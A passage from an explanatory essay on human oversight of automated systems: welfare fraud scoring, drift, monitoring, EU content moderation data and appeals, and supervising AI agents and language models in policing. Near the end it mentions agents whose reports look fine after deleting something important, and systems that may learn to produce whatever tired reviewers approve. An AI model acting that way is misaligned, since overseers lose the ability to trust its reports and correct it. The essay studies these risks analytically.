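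A badly chosen threshold is just as hard to detect from a single case. When an investigator clears an honest claimant, she has found a mistake that could occur at a threshold of 0.7 or 0.4, so she can't tell from it whether the agency chose the right one. She would also need to know how many false claims the software missed.

### Drift

Model drift is a loss of accuracy over time, often because the world has changed since the model was last updated. If rents rise sharply and many honest people have to move twice in a year, the changes of address in the agency's formula will become a weaker sign of fraud. Suppose the share of flagged claimants who are honest rises from 29% to 40% as a result.

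A reviewer who handles 20 flags a month would previously have expected about 6 honest claimants, and would now expect 8. But even at the old rate, she would have seen 8 or more in about one month out of five. Across an office that handles 1,000 flags, the number would rise from about 290 to 400, which is far too large a change to be chance.

People can miss failures much more obvious than drift, as most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did. A reviewer who does notice drift usually can't retrain the model or change the threshold, so she depends on what the Dagstuhl group calls systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that this is difficult too, because signs of trouble may be spread across several parts of a system.

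### What monitoring can and cannot detect

Different counts reveal different faults. The agency could collect at least four:

| What the agency counts | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per month in each district | Broken data, sudden drift | A loss of accuracy that leaves the number of flags unchanged |
| Flags that reviewers clear, by group | Disparities among flagged claimants | False claims that were never flagged, and reviewers' own mistakes |
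| Full investigations of randomly chosen claims | A poor target or threshold | Rare errors and problems in small groups |
| Successful appeals | Recurring mistakes | Harm to people who don't appeal |

The random investigations are the most informative because they don't depend on what the software flagged. But they require the agency to investigate many honest people to learn what its software misses. If 200 of the agency's 3,000 claims are false, a random sample of 300 will contain about 20 false claims and 280 honest ones.

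Analysts also have to choose a standard of fairness and decide which groups to compare, but the agency may not record ethnicity or disability. An average can stay the same while results improve in one district and worsen in another.

Even perfect monitoring would not replace individual consideration. Suppose the agency responds to the disparity between groups A and B by changing the software so that it wrongly flags 15% of honest claimants in each. With 10,000 honest claimants in each group, it will still wrongly flag 3,000 people, as many as before. The system is fairer between groups, but each of those people still needs someone to listen to their explanation and restore their payments.

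### Moderating billions of posts

Online platforms face the same problems with far more decisions. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which collects platforms' reasons for removing or restricting content in the EU, listed 3.8 billion decisions from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Many of them concern goods in online shops, not social media posts. If only 1% were wrong, platforms would have made 38 million mistakes.

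Platforms described 43% of these decisions as fully automated, but people may not have thought carefully about the other 57%. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only as a rubber stamp, and discusses content moderation as a possible example.

Human moderators also see an unrepresentative sample of posts. According to *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, the cases left to them are often the most complex and distressing, and companies often outsource this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Someone who spends the day reviewing borderline threats and graphic violence has little basis for judging how the software treats ordinary posts.

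In *Factors That Matter*, a literature review in the *Weizenbaum Journal of the Digital Society*, Mahlow (2026) identified 14 factors that influence whether human involvement in moderation is meaningful. Mahlow considers human expertise indispensable in designing the software, training it and deciding cases. The review also finds that researchers in different disciplines define and implement "human-in-the-loop" very differently. If so many factors matter, a regulator can learn little about the quality of a decision from a label such as "partly automated".

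Such labels may not be accurate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines 630 million decisions that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted to the database in the second half of 2025. TikTok classified 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X classified almost none of its decisions that way, but it made nearly all of them on the day the content was posted, which the researchers consider implausible without automation. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, but their transparency reports described extensive automated moderation.

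The platforms also have to report how well their moderation software performs. Precision is the share of items it acted on that really broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that it caught:

| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 86.4% | 0.15% |

If these self-reported figures are right, Facebook's software catches 520 of every 1,000 rule-breaking posts and wrongly acts on about 22 acceptable ones. A moderator who checked all 542 would find only about 22 mistakes and would never see the 480 rule-breaking posts that the software missed. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy despite a recall close to zero. Most videos are acceptable, so software that ignores nearly everything will usually be right. But the recall figure is so low that it may result from how YouTube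 calculated it.

Monitoring depends on the data that platforms supply. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but Trujillo and his co-authors found only 169 million in the database. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was 31 days, so a regulator watching for drift would have learned of a problem about a month late. On 2 December 2026, officials and platforms were still discussing data quality and inconsistencies between the two reporting tools, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

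Audits can find faults that no moderator would discover by checking content. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub refused to introduce site-wide age verification because it believed this would push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But Scott and Jahangir note that these audits and risk reports assess companies against the risks named in the Digital Services Act, and don't establish whether users are safe.

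### What appeals add

Article 20 of the DSA lets users challenge a moderation decision, and platforms may not settle these complaints by automated means alone. Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) therefore treats the article as a human-in-the-loop rule. Under this rule, a person reviews the decision after the platform has made it, whereas a benefit officer who must approve a suspension reviews it before it takes effect.

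Users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Individual review therefore changed the result almost 50 million times. Better average accuracy would have prevented some of those mistakes, but it wouldn't have restored the posts and accounts that platforms had already removed. The 30% figure is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, since people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal.

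Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin. The German article *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* reports that the centre disagreed with platforms in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases in which it could examine the content. In more than 7,000 others, the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content, so those cases don't show whether the platform was wrong. Platforms don't have to follow the centre's decisions.

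The centre has started to notice patterns in these disputes that suggest platforms apply their own policies badly. For example, it disagreed with about two-thirds of the removals it examined under policies on restricted goods and services. Individual cases can therefore reveal faults that analysts had not thought to measure, if someone collects the results.

### From scores to text and actions

Scores and removals are at least easy to count. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight becomes harder when a system writes open-ended text, because there is often no single correct answer to check the text against, and the text may contain invented facts. It becomes harder still with AI agents, which plan a task and carry out many steps with little human involvement. An agent may edit files, send messages and use other software faster than its user can follow. The final report can look fine even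 if the agent deleted something important.

Tests before deployment can't cover every sequence of actions, so Mitchell and her co-authors want people to supervise agents while they work. Usually this means the agent asks for permission, but users who receive many requests in a row tend to stop reading them.

Step-by-step review is harder to do well when errors are rare. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 40 steps. If the errors are independent, about 33% of tasks will contain at least one. A user who reviews every step will reduce the number of errors only if her hit rate is more than 99 times her false-alarm rate, because only 1% of steps are wrong. If she reviews whole tasks, her hit rate only has to be more than about twice her false-alarm rate. But an error is harder to find among 40 steps, and by then some steps may already have done damage.

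Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, they argue that people lose the skill to judge work they no longer do themselves. They add a danger that Bainbridge's process plants did not have. Developers often train AI systems on users' approvals, so if tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, the system may learn to produce more of it. This is plausible, but they base it on related research and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

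Mitchell's group proposes several remedies:

- Developers could limit what an agent may do without permission, and show users related changes together instead of one at a time.
- Employers could rotate staff, and give oversight to people who don't benefit from approving the output.
- Employers could also track whether reviewers stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise, although the researchers acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

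They also consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out.

### Are narrow tools really easier to oversee?

Relins and Birks distinguish more sharply between tools built for a single task, which they call narrow AI, and general-purpose AI such as the language models behind chatbots. In their view, people can oversee narrow tools because the person and the tool do different jobs. The tool produces a score with a known accuracy, and an officer decides whether the score makes sense given her professional knowledge and what she knows about the situation, without having to check how the tool reached it.

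Relins and Birks argue that general-purpose AI takes over a police officer's own job of analysis. Suppose it turns 200 pages of witness statements into a two-page summary. To verify the summary, the officer must either already know what the statements contain, in which case she didn't need it, or read all 200 pages, which leaves little or no time saved. They therefore call it incoherent to promise both the full time savings and meaningful human review. They recommend using narrow tools where possible and pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers can show how it behaves in particular police tasks.

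Some checks are easier than this suggests. The officer can compare each date and quotation in the summary with the original in a few minutes. But she can't find omissions that way, such as an alibi on page 140 that the summary leaves out. Relins and Birks also cite a study which found that AI-written code was often unfit for use even when it passed automated tests. Partial checks are therefore worth making, but they can't replace reading the statements.

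Relins and Birks's argument is too optimistic about narrow tools. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had exactly the role it describes, and most of them did worse than the algorithm. The Allegheny workers coped somewhat better with faulty scores. So a familiar role and a simple output make useful oversight possible, but not likely. Relins and Birks also acknowledge that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice.

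The stronger difference is that failures of narrow tools are easier to measure than those of language models. Researchers studying the bail judges could count missed court dates and new arrests. A language model may describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". Someone has to read such descriptions and decide what counts as unfair before an analyst can find that 10% of the descriptions of group A are unfair and 20% of those of group B.

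### Can layered oversight adapt?

Gaube and her co-authors accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails before deployment as well as an officer's review. A police force could, for example, prevent an agent from closing a case or sending information outside the force. These limits would not stop an officer from believing a misleading summary.

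The force could check a random sample of summaries. Suppose its software writes 10,000 a month, and officers read the full statements behind 100 of them. If 8 of the 100 summaries omit an important fact, the rate across all 10,000 is probably between 4% and 15%. The officers have redone only 1% of the work, so the force keeps most of the time it saved and still learns roughly how often the software makes this mistake.

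Relins and Birks would object that no settled standard exists for which facts are important, and that results from one task or version of a model may not apply to the next. The force could partly answer this by publishing its criteria and taking a new sample after every update, which would make monitoring slower and more expensive but still possible.

Sampling would still leave most of the affected people unprotected. At an error rate of 8%, about 800 of the month's summaries would omit something important, and the officers would have found only 8 of them. If one of the others omits a suspect's alibi, someone would have to read her file to discover the omission.
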